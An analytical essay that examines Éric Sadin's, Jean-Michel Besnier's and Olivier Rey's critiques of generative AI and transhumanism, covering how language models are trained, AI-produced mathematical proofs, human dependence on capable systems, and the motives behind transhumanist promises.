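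By 2025 he had come to see the copying of imagination as a turning point in human history. In *Le désert de nous-mêmes* he dates it to 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. For two centuries machines had taken over physical work, and more recently some mental operations. Now, he told Libération (2025), they were taking over tasks that had required intellectual and creative ability, starting with putting one's own thoughts into words.

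*El desierto de nosotros mismos* (Sadin, 2026), the Spanish edition of the book, opens with a fable about nightingales. Young nightingales learn to sing by listening to their elders, and later compete to invent new songs. One morning some of them announce a device that will produce songs on request, without scales or practice. Nearly all the birds accept it at once and say it will free their time for other things, though nobody ever learns what those things are.

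Sadin traces this eagerness to two developments since the late eighteenth century, utilitarianism and the industrial system. In his view, utilitarianism taught people to judge everything by its benefits. The industrial system turned workers who used tools into people who tended machines, and later compensated them with consumer goods. He also presents it as a law of history that once people begin to give up a faculty, most never recover it.

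That law is too strong. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and millions of people still play chess. But they play because they enjoy it, not to produce a result for someone else. Sadin's fear is more plausible for writing, which many people do because they must. He told Libération that crowds of pupils had already given up writing, although writing helps to form thought. He was repeating what he had heard from schools and gave no figures.

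The reviewer in À contretemps' *L'IA et les chimpanzés du futur* admires the book but thinks Sadin sometimes idealises a humanist past. He points out that the old French school of chalk and blackboards also drilled and punished children, and that some teachers had pupils shoulder rulers like rifles. He also thinks Sadin moved from treating AI as a threat to politics in the earlier book to treating it as a change in what humans are in the later one. This shift is smaller than the reviewer suggests, because Sadin was already telling Jardinet about an unprecedented "anthropological break" in 2019.

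Sadin calls the language that AI systems produce the *thanatologos*, from the Greek words for death and speech. He thinks it is dead because it is built from statistics about what people have already said. He expects that as it fills emails, lessons and news, people will lose their own ways of speaking and the world will become dismally uniform.

Similarly, he expects people to generate novels, films and music to suit their own tastes. He calls this "self literature" and "self cinema". For Sadin, art means taking an interest in another person's singular way of seeing, so a reader who orders a novel to her own taste misses the point of reading one, even if the novel is good.

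### Work and *anhumanité*

Sadin also thinks that generative AI has ended "creative destruction", the economist Joseph Schumpeter's term for the way new industries destroy old ones. Earlier technologies eliminated some jobs and created others. According to Sadin, over 70 per cent of the world's jobs are in services, most of them require intellectual or creative abilities, and AI can do more and more of that work at lower cost. He told Libération that displaced workers have no "quaternary" sector to move to.

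The figure fits rich countries such as France but is wrong for the world, where services provide about half of all jobs. A new sector could also appear even though no one can name it yet, just as a weaver in 1800 could not have named the job of software tester. Sadin could make a better argument, which is that displaced workers used to find jobs that machines couldn't do, but if AI can learn new tasks as fast as people can, employers may give the new jobs to machines as well. This argument requires AI to be very capable, which is hard to reconcile with calling its language a dead copy.

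*Anhumanité* is Sadin's word for a condition in which humans intervene less and less in the course of events. Some systems organise how things run, others exercise people's faculties for them, and humanoid robots will soon do household tasks. Sadin asks what role people will then have on Earth. He attributes this condition jointly to technology companies seeking profit, politicians who believe in innovation, employers cutting costs, and billions of users who like convenience and distraction. He does not blame a tyrant, and he thinks talk of "technofascism" is simplistic.

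In the 2016 extract, Sadin predicted the "eradication of the human figure", in which people hand over judging and acting to systems that do both better. Some AI safety researchers describe a similar process, which they call gradual disempowerment. Sadin dismissed the fear that AI would exterminate humanity as a fantasy that attributes to machines a jealous rival's urge to destroy.

### Do language models only repeat what people have said?

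Sadin bases his case for the *thanatologos* on a claim about how language models work. He told Libération that a model selects the word that has most often followed the previous one in records of past use, so its output tends to reproduce the past more than it creates anything new. Humans, he says, each connect ideas by association in their own way and do not know what they are about to say. He sees the freedom of language in that unpredictability.

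A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given all the text so far, which can run to many thousands of words. In the first stage of training, a computer goes through an enormous collection of texts, compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token more probable. The penalty for each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the right token. The penalty is about 0.7 if that probability was one in two, and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred.

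Sadin describes an older and much simpler method, counting which word most often follows another. Counting cannot produce what current models write, because almost any passage of a few dozen words is new, so there is no record of what usually comes after it. Suppose a text reads, "The town had eleven bridges and the flood destroyed four, so the number still standing was". A model that was not trained on this sentence can give "seven" a high probability only if it has learned something that works like subtraction. Learning to predict text therefore also means learning some of the regularities that the text describes. Chatbots also often pick at random from several likely tokens instead of always choosing the likeliest, so they can answer the same question in different ways, although random variation is not the same as originality.

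Developers then train the model further by giving it examples of good answers, asking people to compare its attempts, and adjusting it towards the ones people prefer. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check whether an answer is right. The model tries a problem many times, and the training makes the steps that led to correct answers more probable. A correct method that no human has written down earns the same reward as one from a textbook. The model still produces one token after another, but common usage no longer determines which tokens are most probable. Developers were already training models this way when Sadin gave his interview in October 2025.

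A year later, AI systems produced mathematics that he would find hard to explain. One result concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some set of yes-or-no choices can meet every condition on a list, where each condition can be met in up to three ways. With *n* choices there are 2^*n* combinations. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that any method for solving 3-SAT takes time that grows exponentially with *n* in the hardest cases. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, October 2026) refutes the hypothesis by giving a method whose running time grows more slowly. Anthropic says one of its internal models found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Computer scientists had based many other results on the hypothesis. A program that reproduced what people most often wrote about 3-SAT would have repeated the hypothesis rather than found an algorithm that refutes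 it.

In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (November 2026) reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The statement implies that no short sequence of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of a large square table of numbers, which is a sum of products of its entries. Most specialists already believed this, but they had been looking for a proof since the late 1970s, and no text contained one for a model to copy. In *VP ≠ VNP*, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (November 2026) called the result "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year".

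Sadin could reply that the models recombined techniques from human papers. They probably did, but mathematicians do the same, and if recombination counts as reproduction, hardly any human proof is new. His contrast between probability and freedom doesn't help him, because nobody knows in advance which token a model will draw at random, just as a person may not know what she will say next.

His premise is therefore false as a general claim about what language models can do, but it may be partly true of what they usually write. A computer cannot check a condolence letter the way it can check a proof. When developers train a model towards answers that most people like, its answers may well be bland. If millions of people then use a few models for their letters and essays, their writing may become more alike. Sadin cannot settle this by defining the technology, but researchers could measure it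 by comparing texts from before and after 2022.

### Dependence on capable systems

Several of Sadin's other worries do not depend on the premise, and some become more serious without it. A pupil who hands in a chatbot's essay has not practised arranging her thoughts, and she is more tempted to hand in a brilliant essay than a dull one. His concern that people will stop speaking in their own name does not depend on the premise either. A man who sends his brother an apology written by a machine has not quite apologised, even if the wording is original.

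Dependence may also grow as systems improve. A doctor who finds an error in her diagnostic software every week will keep checking it. If it errs once in five years, she may stop checking and eventually lose the ability to do so. Sadin adds that chatbots now act as psychological coaches for people who expect them to know everything. Better chatbots would keep more of these users, including those who would be better off talking to a friend.

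But capable AI does not always make people passive. OpenAI had also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, October 2026) reports that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. They could study OpenAI's proof, which the proof-checking program Lean had verified, so they did not have to trust the machine. The woman whom Pymetrics rejected, by contrast, received a verdict with no reasons. The employer will probably never learn whether it was right either, since she won't get the chance to do the job. Sadin's argument about authority applies best to decisions like this one, where the person affected cannot test the system's verdict.

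Sadin told Libération in October 2025 that people had "two or three years" to insist on a say in decisions that concern them. After that, he said, automation would be entrenched and it would be too late to undo it. His deadline would therefore fall between the autumn of 2027 and the autumn of 2028. The book ends with seven demands and seven kinds of action for the time that remains, and he had already organised the counter-summit in Paris.

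He had given a similar timeframe in July 2020, when he told Cortes that humans were still in control but that everything could change within three years. ChatGPT appeared a little over two years later, so his warning looks accurate in hindsight, although he had not said then that the change would be final.

Sadin doesn't explain why the period should be two or three years, or how anyone would know it had ended. One reason for a deadline of some kind is that organisations lose skills. If an insurer dismisses the people who assess claims by hand, it can rehire them a year later. After ten years most of them will have retired, and nobody will have trained their successors. Skills would disappear at different times in different trades, and a government could delay this by requiring firms to keep some people who can do the work without the machine.

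## Why people come to want a successor to humanity, according to Besnier

In *Demain les posthumains*, first published in 2009, Besnier (2012) asks why anyone would be glad to see humans replaced. Sadin's explanation for the spread of AI, mainly profit and convenience, doesn't answer that. The book's subtitle is the question of whether the future still needs us, and Besnier describes an "impatience to flee the human condition". In a May 2023 lecture at the Institut Diderot, he attributed this impatience to people feeling inferior to the things they make and growing tired of being themselves. In his view, they then start to see birth, illness and death as defects, until a replacement seems like good news.

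### Shame and fatigue

Besnier takes the first part of this explanation from Günther Anders, a German philosopher who wrote in the 1950s about "Promethean shame", the discouragement people feel when the things they make are better and more powerful than they are. For example, a singer might compare her voice with a recording that software has corrected and decide that her voice is the faulty one.

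Anders also described a "malaise of singularity", the unease people feel because each of them is one of a kind and therefore has to die, whereas a factory can replace a broken light bulb with an identical one. He recalled a dying man who asked whether there was some way to preserve him like tinned fruit, or to find him a spare man.

Besnier combines this with *La fatigue d'être soi* (1998), in which the French sociologist Alain Ehrenberg argued that depression had replaced guilt as the typical disorder of the age. People feel guilty when they break a rule, but inadequate when they fail to make something of themselves as expected. Besnier adds that some people who feel inadequate hide their emptiness by keeping frantically busy. He concludes that humanity has begun to disparage itself in front of a world it made and can no longer master.

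Ehrenberg's and Anders's ideas don't fit together as well as Besnier suggests. Ehrenberg's depressed people fall short of society's expectations, while Anders's ashamed people fall short of a machine. The dying man may simply have been afraid of death, as people were before tinned food existed. Besnier also attributes the fatigue to whole societies, but if nearly everyone feels it, something else must explain why only a few people become transhumanists.

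### Made or given

Besnier thinks people feel this shame particularly about their birth, because nobody chooses to be born or picks their body. He credits Anders and Hannah Arendt with noticing that modern people resent whatever is given to them and would rather depend only on what they have made. As a result, he says, people ask less often what a human being is and more often what they want to turn it into.

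In *L'offensive transhumaniste contre la naissance*, written in 2019, Besnier (2026) contrasts this attitude with that of the philosopher Hans Jonas, who asked people to treat nature as they treat a newborn. A newborn's fragility makes adults adjust to it and protect it. Besnier thinks assisted reproduction reflects the opposite attitude, because it corrects nature and could let parents order a child to specification. Yet he says we should "certainly not" go back to natural births without ultrasound scans. He wants people to care about vulnerability again but admits that he is still looking for a way to bring this about.

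According to the lecture, transhumanists always begin with reproductive technology, to prove that making humans is feasible. They then move on to drugs against suffering, tiny robots that destroy tumours, treatments for ageing and finally the end of death, if necessary by copying the brain's contents onto silicon. Besnier thinks that removing birth, suffering, illness, ageing and death amounts to removing the human. He compares this ambition with that of the ancient gnostics.

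That conclusion holds only if these five things define a human being. A woman who never falls ill is still human, although a creature that lacked all five might be too different from us to count as one. People's motives don't fit the conclusion either. Couples who use assisted reproduction usually want a baby, who will be as fragile as any other.

The American philosopher Michael Sandel also argues that people should accept their nature as a gift. In *Humanisme, transhumanisme, posthumanisme*, Hottois (2013) reports two replies. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan answered that a gift needs a giver, and that nothing in nature could be one. The philosopher Frances Kamm pointed out that people can seek mastery in order to do good with it.

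In the lecture, Besnier mentions a better argument, from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who asked how a clone could become autonomous if its constitution resulted from someone else's programming. This argument doesn't assume a giver, because it requires only that no other person did the choosing. A daughter whose parents selected her genes for musical talent could complain that they had decided something that was hers to decide, but she couldn't make that complaint if she had her genes by chance.

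Habermas's argument applies to people who design others, not to people who exercise what the transhumanist Anders Sandberg calls "morphological freedom", the freedom to alter one's own body. Besnier regards this freedom as a necessary stage on the way to the posthuman. Habermas's argument is also no reason to think that parents who choose their child's genes dislike being human.

### Signs and signals

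Besnier thinks digital culture makes it easier to accept a replacement for humanity because it lowers people's idea of what speech is. He distinguishes signs, which invite other signs as a remark invites a reply, from signals, which call for a behaviour as a red light does. He says digital culture has reduced language to signals by constantly prompting people to react, and that this weakens the inner dialogue in which they step back from a prompt. For him, intelligence includes the ability to resist automatic reactions, and even to do useless things such as writing poetry.

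Phone notifications fit the description well. Companies send them to get people to pick up their phones, and can count how many do.

ChatGPT fits Besnier's explanation less well. He told his audience that it only produces signals, because each word follows statistically from the last, an account with the same faults as Sadin's. When a magazine asked André Comte-Sponville, the philosopher who directs the Institut Diderot, for an article about ChatGPT, he had the program write one and found it flat but not stupid. He also had it write a love poem for his wife, which was neither a masterpiece nor absurd. He agreed that there was no consciousness behind the words, but it troubled him that the program could do the job without it.

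A chatbot's answer can be a sign by Besnier's definition, because a user who reads it, disagrees and writes back has taken it as an invitation to dialogue. Besnier uses "signal" both for how the program computes its words and for what the words make people do, but words can be signals in one sense and not the other. He could reply that a dialogue needs somebody else who means what they say. That is plausible, but the distinction between signs and signals would then depend on consciousness, and he would have to explain why a machine can't have it.

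Besnier's better evidence is what some enthusiasts say about language. According to him, Kevin Warwick, a British cybernetics researcher who experiments with implanted chips, blames language for lies and endless disagreement and hopes to replace it with direct communication between brains. But people also disagree because they want different things. If a husband wants to emigrate and his wife doesn't, connecting their brains would help them learn this faster but wouldn't resolve it. Besnier sees a precedent for Warwick's hope in *Walden Two*, a novel by the psychologist B. F. Skinner about a small community that runs on stimulus and response and has no conflict. He has a point, since anyone who thinks of humans as sets of reactions will see little to lose in replacing them.

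### Rupture or progress

Besnier calls it fallacious to present transhumanism as the next stage of human progress, as transhumanists often do, and says they are not heirs of the Enlightenment. He defines progress as continuous and as preserving humanity's chances. People who wait for a self-conscious AI, or for the Singularity as a form of salvation, want a mutation, and he holds that a mutation always involves a rupture. Being replaced by a machine would not improve people's lives the way halving a hospital's infant deaths does.

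Besnier had been less categorical in 2019. He described transhumanism as a continuation of modern ideals because it refuses to let fate impose anything on people. But he wrote that transhumanists want to break with nature, whereas modern thinkers such as Condorcet kept humans in continuity with it.

Transhumanists cite Condorcet too. In *A history of transhumanist thought*, Bostrom (2005) traces the movement's humanist ancestry to the Renaissance writer Pico della Mirandola, who described man as free to shape himself. He then turns to Francis Bacon, who wanted science to master nature for human benefit, and to Kant and Condorcet. He argues that transhumanism is rooted in this "rational humanism", and that its concern for everyone's welfare brings it at least as close to John Stuart Mill as to Nietzsche.

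Condorcet is Besnier's best example. In the 1790s he asked whether it was absurd to expect a time when people would die only from extraordinary accidents or an ever slower decline. He thought the average lifespan might have no fixed limit, though people would not become immortal. The American transhumanist James Hughes calls him "our proto-transhumanist Enlightenment hero". Transhumanists have also honoured Bacon. According to the website Critical Posthumanism, Max More, a founder of transhumanism, suggested a new calendar starting from the publication of Bacon's *Novum Organum* in 1620.

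The historian Zoltán Boldizsár Simon writes that transhumanists use the Enlightenment to make their views respectable, although the leading ones rarely appeal openly to Condorcet's doctrine that humanity can perfect itself. But Condorcet's ideas are harder to reconcile with Besnier's position than with Bostrom's. Condorcet hoped to eliminate most illness and postpone death without limit, which is a large part of what Besnier says would abolish the human. Heirs of the Enlightenment have also favoured sharp breaks with the past. The French revolutionaries, for example, abolished the monarchy and introduced a new calendar.

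Besnier's claim that a mutation needs a rupture is also doubtful. Julian Huxley, the British biologist who popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957, imagined future people as different from us as we are from Peking Man, an early human whose fossils were found in China, but he still wrote of "man remaining man". Evolution has produced differences that large through small changes, with no generation that would have seemed alien to its parents.

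Besnier's argument works better if it is about who benefits. A person who lives to 150 has gained something, while a person replaced by a machine, even gradually, has not. The argument then applies to transhumanists who look forward to being replaced, but not to those who want longer lives. Bostrom reports that transhumanists disagree even about the Singularity, which some consider likely, while others think AI will probably never cause any very sudden change.

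### Hottois's more favourable reading

In *Visages du trans/posthumanisme a la lumiere de la question de l’humanisme*, Hottois (2015) agrees with Bostrom that transhumanism continues the Enlightenment. He thinks traditional humanists accepted Copernicus but have hardly absorbed Darwin. They expect people to improve through education and fairer institutions, and accept technology inside the body only for healing. Transhumanists would also use technologies that change the body, and they think in terms of the millions of years over which species evolve. Hottois wants the movement to keep older humanist values, including individual liberty, solidarity and equality.

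In Hottois's version, the future stays open, and people go on improving their condition indefinitely rather than waiting for a final state. He accepts that this way of thinking is dangerous, because people could apply evolutionary ideas crudely and end up with a barbaric world.

Hottois also concedes to Besnier that transhumanism, by fighting ageing and death, makes a "rupture" with a long philosophical tradition of teaching people to accept that they are finite. But Besnier thinks that accepting limits is essential to humanism, while Hottois thinks that humanism can do without it. This is a disagreement about how people should live, so the history of the Enlightenment can't settle it.

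Besnier and Hottois also give different explanations for the wish to live on. Deprez reports that Hottois derives it from the natural desire to stay in existence, which requires no comparison with machines. Bostrom's history supports Hottois because it begins long before computers existed. It starts with Gilgamesh, the king in a Sumerian epic of about 1700 BC who looked for a plant that would save him from death.

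But the desire to stay alive is a reason not to want a successor, and Besnier tends to treat the two wishes as one. In *Humanity*, an article for the journal *Futuribles*, he describes transhumanists as people who want technology to make up for human failings so that the species can avoid a sorry end. These people want to rescue humanity, whatever one thinks of their method.

Hottois defends transhumanism "properly understood", which lets him leave out the transhumanists who embarrass him. Deprez objects that Hottois also neglects competition. Hottois thinks everyone should be free to refuse enhancement, but this freedom means little if employers prefer enhanced applicants.

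### The exchange with Kyrou

In the lecture Besnier said that people want the end of the human either because they think humans are feeble, as transhumanists do, or because they think humans are harmful, as many ecologists do. Among the ecological thinkers he named the French sociologist Bruno Latour and the Belgian philosopher Isabelle Stengers, who want humans and non-humans to meet in a kind of parliament.

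Ariel Kyrou, a journalist and essayist on new technology, objected from the audience that this was a dangerous shortcut. He said that thinkers such as Stengers and the American theorist Donna Haraway take limits seriously, while transhumanists want to abolish them. Transhumanists also want to merge with their own machines, so paradoxically they never really leave the human behind. The ecologists, he said, want to return to the body and to a material world that includes animals, plants and minerals. Reversing Besnier's vocabulary, he said they denounce Promethean arrogance rather than suffer from Promethean shame.

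Besnier agreed that ecologists and transhumanists should not be confused, and that ecologists value the body in a way transhumanists don't. But he maintained that both want to be done with the human as it has existed until now, since ecologists like Latour reject the human who stands apart from nature and preys on it. He cited the Extropians, the movement More founded, as a link between the two groups. They wanted technology to resist entropy, the tendency of physical systems to run down, and Besnier associated them with schemes such as reflecting sunlight with small mirrors or moving the Earth further from the Sun. Kyrou replied that many of the thinkers he had named oppose geo-engineering. Comte-Sponville partly agreed with each of them, saying that most people in both camps share an "antihumanism" despite their opposite views of technology.

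Besnier's example shows only that some transhumanists took an interest in the climate, not that ecologists want a successor to humanity. His case depends on using "the end of the human" in two senses. Latour wanted people to stop thinking of themselves as separate from nature, which they could do and still survive, but a species that hands over to machines may die out.

Katherine Hayles, an American literary scholar included in Hottois's survey, makes Besnier's grouping even harder to defend. She calls herself a posthumanist, but she hopes for a posthuman who "recognizes and celebrates finitude as a condition of human being". Besnier ended his lecture with almost the same advice, saying that people who reject posthumanism must make their peace with human finitude.

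### Evidence about actual transhumanists

As evidence, Besnier recalls a transhumanist meeting in Paris where an American speaker, "James Hughes, I think", argued that people should become more like machines. A woman protested that we are not robots, because we have consciousness. The speaker threw up his arms, said "alas!", and then said that consciousness had been useful under natural selection but was now a brake that people would have to get rid of.

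The speaker's "alas" fits Besnier's theory, but Besnier isn't sure who said it, and it doesn't sound like Hughes's published views. According to Hottois, Hughes wants a democratic state to make some enhancements available to everyone, and would grant rights to beings according to capacities that include consciousness. Hughes also criticises the computer scientist Hans Moravec, who wrote that he didn't care if robots replaced humans, because it is natural for one species to succeed another. Moravec is the clearest case of the attitude Besnier describes, but he justifies it with a view of evolution that he could hold without feeling shame.

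The sociologist of science Andrew Pickering does express shame about today's humans, whom he calls "a species that I find vaguely shameful" in a passage Hottois quotes. He hopes they will become more interesting. But he isn't comparing people with machines, and he criticises transhumanists for clinging to the Enlightenment's ideal of reason.

Dorthe's *Malédiction des objets absents* (2019) draws on long fieldwork inside the transhumanist movement, especially in the Association Française Transhumaniste. The members he studied were more like an audience for the promises of scientists and companies than like engineers who mistake their dreams for reality. They often found existing devices frustrating to use, and valued them mainly as clues to the future. As activists they were hesitant and worked hard to appear rational and respectable. They seldom discussed ecology, which further supports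 Kyrou.

People who lose patience with their gadgets don't seem humbled by them, so Dorthe's description suggests hope more than Promethean shame. But the description doesn't test Besnier's theory, because someone ashamed of being human might not tell a visiting researcher. Researchers could test it properly by asking transhumanists and comparable people whether they feel inferior to machines and whether they would welcome a successor, and checking whether the answers are correlated.

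A full explanation would also have to consider economic and military motives. Besnier calls the 2002 American report *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance* the breviary of transhumanism. According to Hottois, the report recommends enhancement as a condition for keeping the United States competitive and secure, and devotes one of its six main parts to national security. An official who is content with himself can still support such a programme because he fears that a rival army will have better soldiers.

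Without evidence of this kind, Besnier's diagnosis resembles Laurent Alexandre's reply that a person who didn't want immortality must be depressed. Besnier objected to that reply, and a transhumanist whom he describes as tired of being himself could object to the diagnosis in the same way.

Besnier's theory has even less support when applied to AI researchers, because Dorthe studied activists and Besnier draws mostly on activists, writers and entrepreneurs. A researcher may build AI systems because the problems interest her or because the job pays well. Those who warn that AI could kill everyone dread the replacement they should welcome if Besnier is right. He might answer that their dread conceals a wish, but then no attitude could count against his theory.

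Besnier doesn't reduce every fear about machines to psychology. He said in a talk that he sometimes works with researchers from the French defence procurement agency. Seven or eight years earlier, everyone there had taken it for granted that a soldier controlled each drone remotely, but some drones now acted on their own initiative, which had left some soldiers "demoralised". One would have to examine the drones to find out how much control those soldiers had really lost. Besnier added that it was not wholly implausible that machines would one day build other machines.

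## Why promises that will not be kept still matter, according to Rey

Besnier asks why anyone would welcome a successor to humanity. Rey doesn't think one is coming, and asks who benefits while people wait for it. *Leurre et malheur du transhumanisme* (Rey, 2020; first published in 2018) treats transhumanist promises as lures that get people to accept an increasingly artificial life. Rey argues that these promises have to become more extravagant as the world gets closer to collapse.

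### Promises that serve a business

In his 2019 lecture, Rey said that immortality, the fusion of humans with machines and the copying of minds onto computers are not serious prospects. He thinks these ideas come from applying a computer engineer's way of thinking to living things. In a radio debate in December 2017, he criticized Laurent Alexandre for repeatedly defining the brain as a computer made of meat. According to *L'homme du futur* (de Lorgeril, 2019), Alexandre played the phrase down but didn't deny it.

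Rey complains that transhumanists have mistaken a metaphor for a fact, but a belief can start as a metaphor and still be right. People compared the heart to a pump, and surgeons can now keep a patient alive with a mechanical one. Rey's better objection is that thinking involves the whole body, because hormones play an essential part in decisions, so a copy of the brain's wiring would leave out much of the mind. He says uploading is meaningless to any real specialist. An enthusiast could answer that a computer might simulate the hormones too, which would make the task harder but not meaningless. In 2024, researchers published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a diagram is not a working copy. Rey is right that uploading is remote, but he hasn't shown that it is impossible.

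Transhumanists often reply that large companies wouldn't invest in something that can't work. Rey answers that investors make serious mistakes, and that a company may support a project because it helps its current business, even if the project never succeeds.

This is a good answer. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that uploading is possible, and then learns that Google is paying for research on it. By Bayes' rule, she should multiply her odds by the probability that Google would pay if uploading were possible, divided by the probability that it would pay if uploading were impossible. If Google gains from the publicity either way, the two probabilities are about equal, so her estimate stays at about 1 per cent. But by the same reasoning, Rey cannot treat a promise's usefulness to a company as a sign that the promise is false, since drug companies make a lot of money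 from insulin, which works. He therefore needs his separate arguments about brains and bodies to show that the promise is false.

A false promise can still do harm when people give something up because they believe it. A town that hands its land to a mining company for a gold seam that doesn't exist has still lost the land. Other harms occur only if the promise comes at least partly true. In *Le vivant est irréductible*, an interview with Cognard, Kayser and Perraut Soliveres, the philosopher and psychoanalyst Miguel Benasayag argues, much as Rey does, that augmentation is scientifically unworkable and that it is also preparing a world of apartheid. But nobody can be excluded from an immortality that doesn't exist, so an apartheid between the augmented and everyone else would need augmentations that work, or at least ones that employers believe in.

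### Innovation without progress

To explain why companies need such large promises, Rey turns to the philosopher Jean-François Lyotard. *La condition postmoderne* (1979) argued that two "grand narratives" had once justified science. The political one held that science would dispel superstition, free people from their old masters and let them relieve their suffering. The other came from nineteenth-century German universities, where scholars saw knowledge as the fulfilment of the life of the mind. Both lost credibility in the twentieth century, because science had helped to enslave people as well as to free them. Efficiency replaced them, so a technical move now counts as good if it produces more or uses less, whether or not it is true or just.

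Rey concludes that people used to pursue progress and now merely praise innovation, without knowing whether a given innovation makes anything better. Many therefore begin to doubt that keeping up is worth the exhaustion, which is bad for consumption. Companies respond by promising more. Someone who no longer believes that a new device will improve the world may still want it as a step towards living a thousand years. The older narratives addressed humanity as a whole, whereas transhumanists offer to augment people one at a time. Rey says the social question doesn't exist for transhumanists.

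That is too strong, because Rey himself mentions Technoprog, a French transhumanist association that campaigns for universal access to augmentation. He wonders whether its members are being silly or cynical. He calls it a "sinister joke" to promote unlimited technology and trust democracy to prevent abuses, in a passage quoted in *Engaño y daño del transhumanismo* (Barahona Plaza, 2021), a review of the Spanish edition of his book. He may be right that democratic control would fail, but people who hope for it can be sincere and intelligent.

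The weak point in Rey's theory of the lure is that he gives no evidence that people accept ordinary devices because they have heard extraordinary promises. Most people who buy a smartwatch probably want to count steps or read messages. Researchers could test his theory by describing the same health tracker to two groups, telling only one about research on ending ageing, and comparing how much monitoring each group accepts.

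Inf'OGM's *Le transhumanisme dévoile le leurre du Progrès* (2019), a review from a French group that monitors genetically modified crops, reports that Rey finds the same sales pitch for those crops and for transhumanism. Promoters of the crops announce a new era that will solve problems such as world hunger, then say that humans have been doing the same thing since the Neolithic, and finally add that nobody can stop progress anyway. The promise of a new era attracts investors and the appeal to the Neolithic reassures the public, but a technique can hardly be both revolutionary and ten thousand years old. Transhumanists similarly promise a new kind of human, then point out that people already wear glasses.

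### Diminished people

Rey blames the companies, but he also thinks their customers are receptive because technology has already diminished them. In the seminar *The superman, a dream of the diminished man*, summarised by Anne Lécu, he takes an example from the social critic Ivan Illich. Cars were supposed to shorten distances, but once people had them, homes, shops and workplaces moved further apart. Someone who could once have walked to work now can't, even though her legs are fine. According to Barahona Plaza, Rey thinks that companies want to take people's bodies away from them in this way and sell them back in detachable parts.

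In the lecture, Rey used another of Illich's ideas, "generalised speed", to argue that augmentation would widen inequality even if everyone had it. Generalised speed counts the hours a driver works to pay for the car as part of the journey:

generalised speed = distance ÷ (travel time + working time needed to pay for the car)

Suppose two people each drive 12,000 kilometres a year at 40 kilometres an hour, which takes 300 hours, and each car costs 6,000 euros a year. A cleaner who earns 10 euros an hour works 600 hours to pay for hers, so she spends 900 hours a year driving and working for the car. Her generalised speed is 12,000 ÷ 900, or about 13 kilometres an hour, which she could match on a bicycle. A lawyer who earns 200 euros an hour works only 30 hours for his, so his generalised speed is about 36 kilometres an hour, nearly three times hers.

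The argument would apply to an expensive implant that everyone needed in order to find work, but not to cheap augmentations. A vaccine, for example, gives a healthy person a resistance she didn't have before, and may cost her less than an hour's wages. Vaccines also count against a claim by Luc Perrinot, a doctor in Rey's audience, that every attempt to augment healthy people had totally failed. Rey welcomed Perrinot's remark as what he had meant by calling transhumanism a lure.

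### The cyborg and the floating island

Rey's history of the cyborg makes augmentation look more like an emergency measure than a triumph. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, the United States committed itself to space travel. On long voyages, the human body would be the weakest part of the equipment. In 1960, Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline proposed in the journal *Astronautics* to change the body's functions to suit space, which they thought more logical than recreating an earthly environment there. They called the altered astronaut a cyborg, short for cybernetic organism.

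The cyborg was therefore a person equipped to live somewhere unfit for people. Rey thinks augmentation now serves the same purpose on Earth, as people make the planet less habitable. He cites Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who wrote in the 1950s that humans had changed their environment so radically that they must now change themselves to live in it.

The origin of a word doesn't settle what people want today, and Clynes saw the cyborg as a way of freeing people to live elsewhere in the universe. Space agencies also chose the solution that he and Kline had thought less logical, and crews have lived on the International Space Station since 2000 in cabins filled with ordinary air. But Rey's story suggests that it is useful to ask of any augmentation whether somebody could have changed the conditions instead. For example, rather than give a nurse a pill that keeps her alert through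 a double shift, a hospital could hire a second nurse.

Rey sees the same wish to escape in seasteading, the project of founding small libertarian communities on floating platforms. The Seasteading Institute has promoted it since 2008. In a 2017 book, the institute's president, Joe Quirk, calls 2050 a "deadly deadline", when shortages of water, food, oil, fish, phosphates and land will coincide. Quirk promises floating cities will help feed the hungry and cure the sick. Rey thinks this solution is so small beside the problems that its advocates must be cynics or simpletons, and probably both. He thinks they intend to watch the disaster from their platforms.

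He judges transhumanists the same way. They sense that a decent life on Earth is under threat, he says, but expect more technology to save them personally, and forget that the factories and power stations behind it may collapse first. He calls this a form of survivalism that relies on implants. The seasteaders are weak evidence for that, since there aren't many of them and few transhumanists want to live at sea. But the seasteaders' own plans have fared badly. The institute's agreement with the government of French Polynesia for platforms in its lagoons lapsed before anyone built one.

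### The monitored animal

Rey's main example of a company that profits from the lure is Google, which he calls the firm that most ardently supports transhumanist ideas. Google had formed alliances with drug makers such as Pfizer, Novartis and Sanofi. It could collect and analyse enormous amounts of data, and the drug makers could use the correlations in that data to offer each customer products supposedly suited to them.

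Verily (2017), the health company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, announced a study with Duke and Stanford universities that would follow about 10,000 people for at least four years. Participants would wear a wrist device every day, visit a clinic repeatedly, give blood and saliva, and answer surveys. Verily would store the data on Google's cloud. It wanted to map human health and find early signs of diseases such as cancer.

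Rey objects that a healthy person is someone who doesn't have to think about her health. If she checks it all day, she has lost part of what she was trying to protect, even if every reading is normal. Inf'OGM quotes a passage of the book in which he adds a commercial motive, saying that constant surveillance leads people to spend more and more on their health.

Rey fears that man, whom Aristotle called a political animal, will become a "monitored animal", permanently connected to a system that watches and guides him. He compares this condition to that of an infant at the breast, with the network in place of the mother. In the 2020 article, Rey imagines people paying to maintain and update their implants on top of their other unavoidable bills. If they rebelled, as the *gilets jaunes* did in France from 2018, the system's owners could remotely switch off the functions that people had forgotten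 how to live without.

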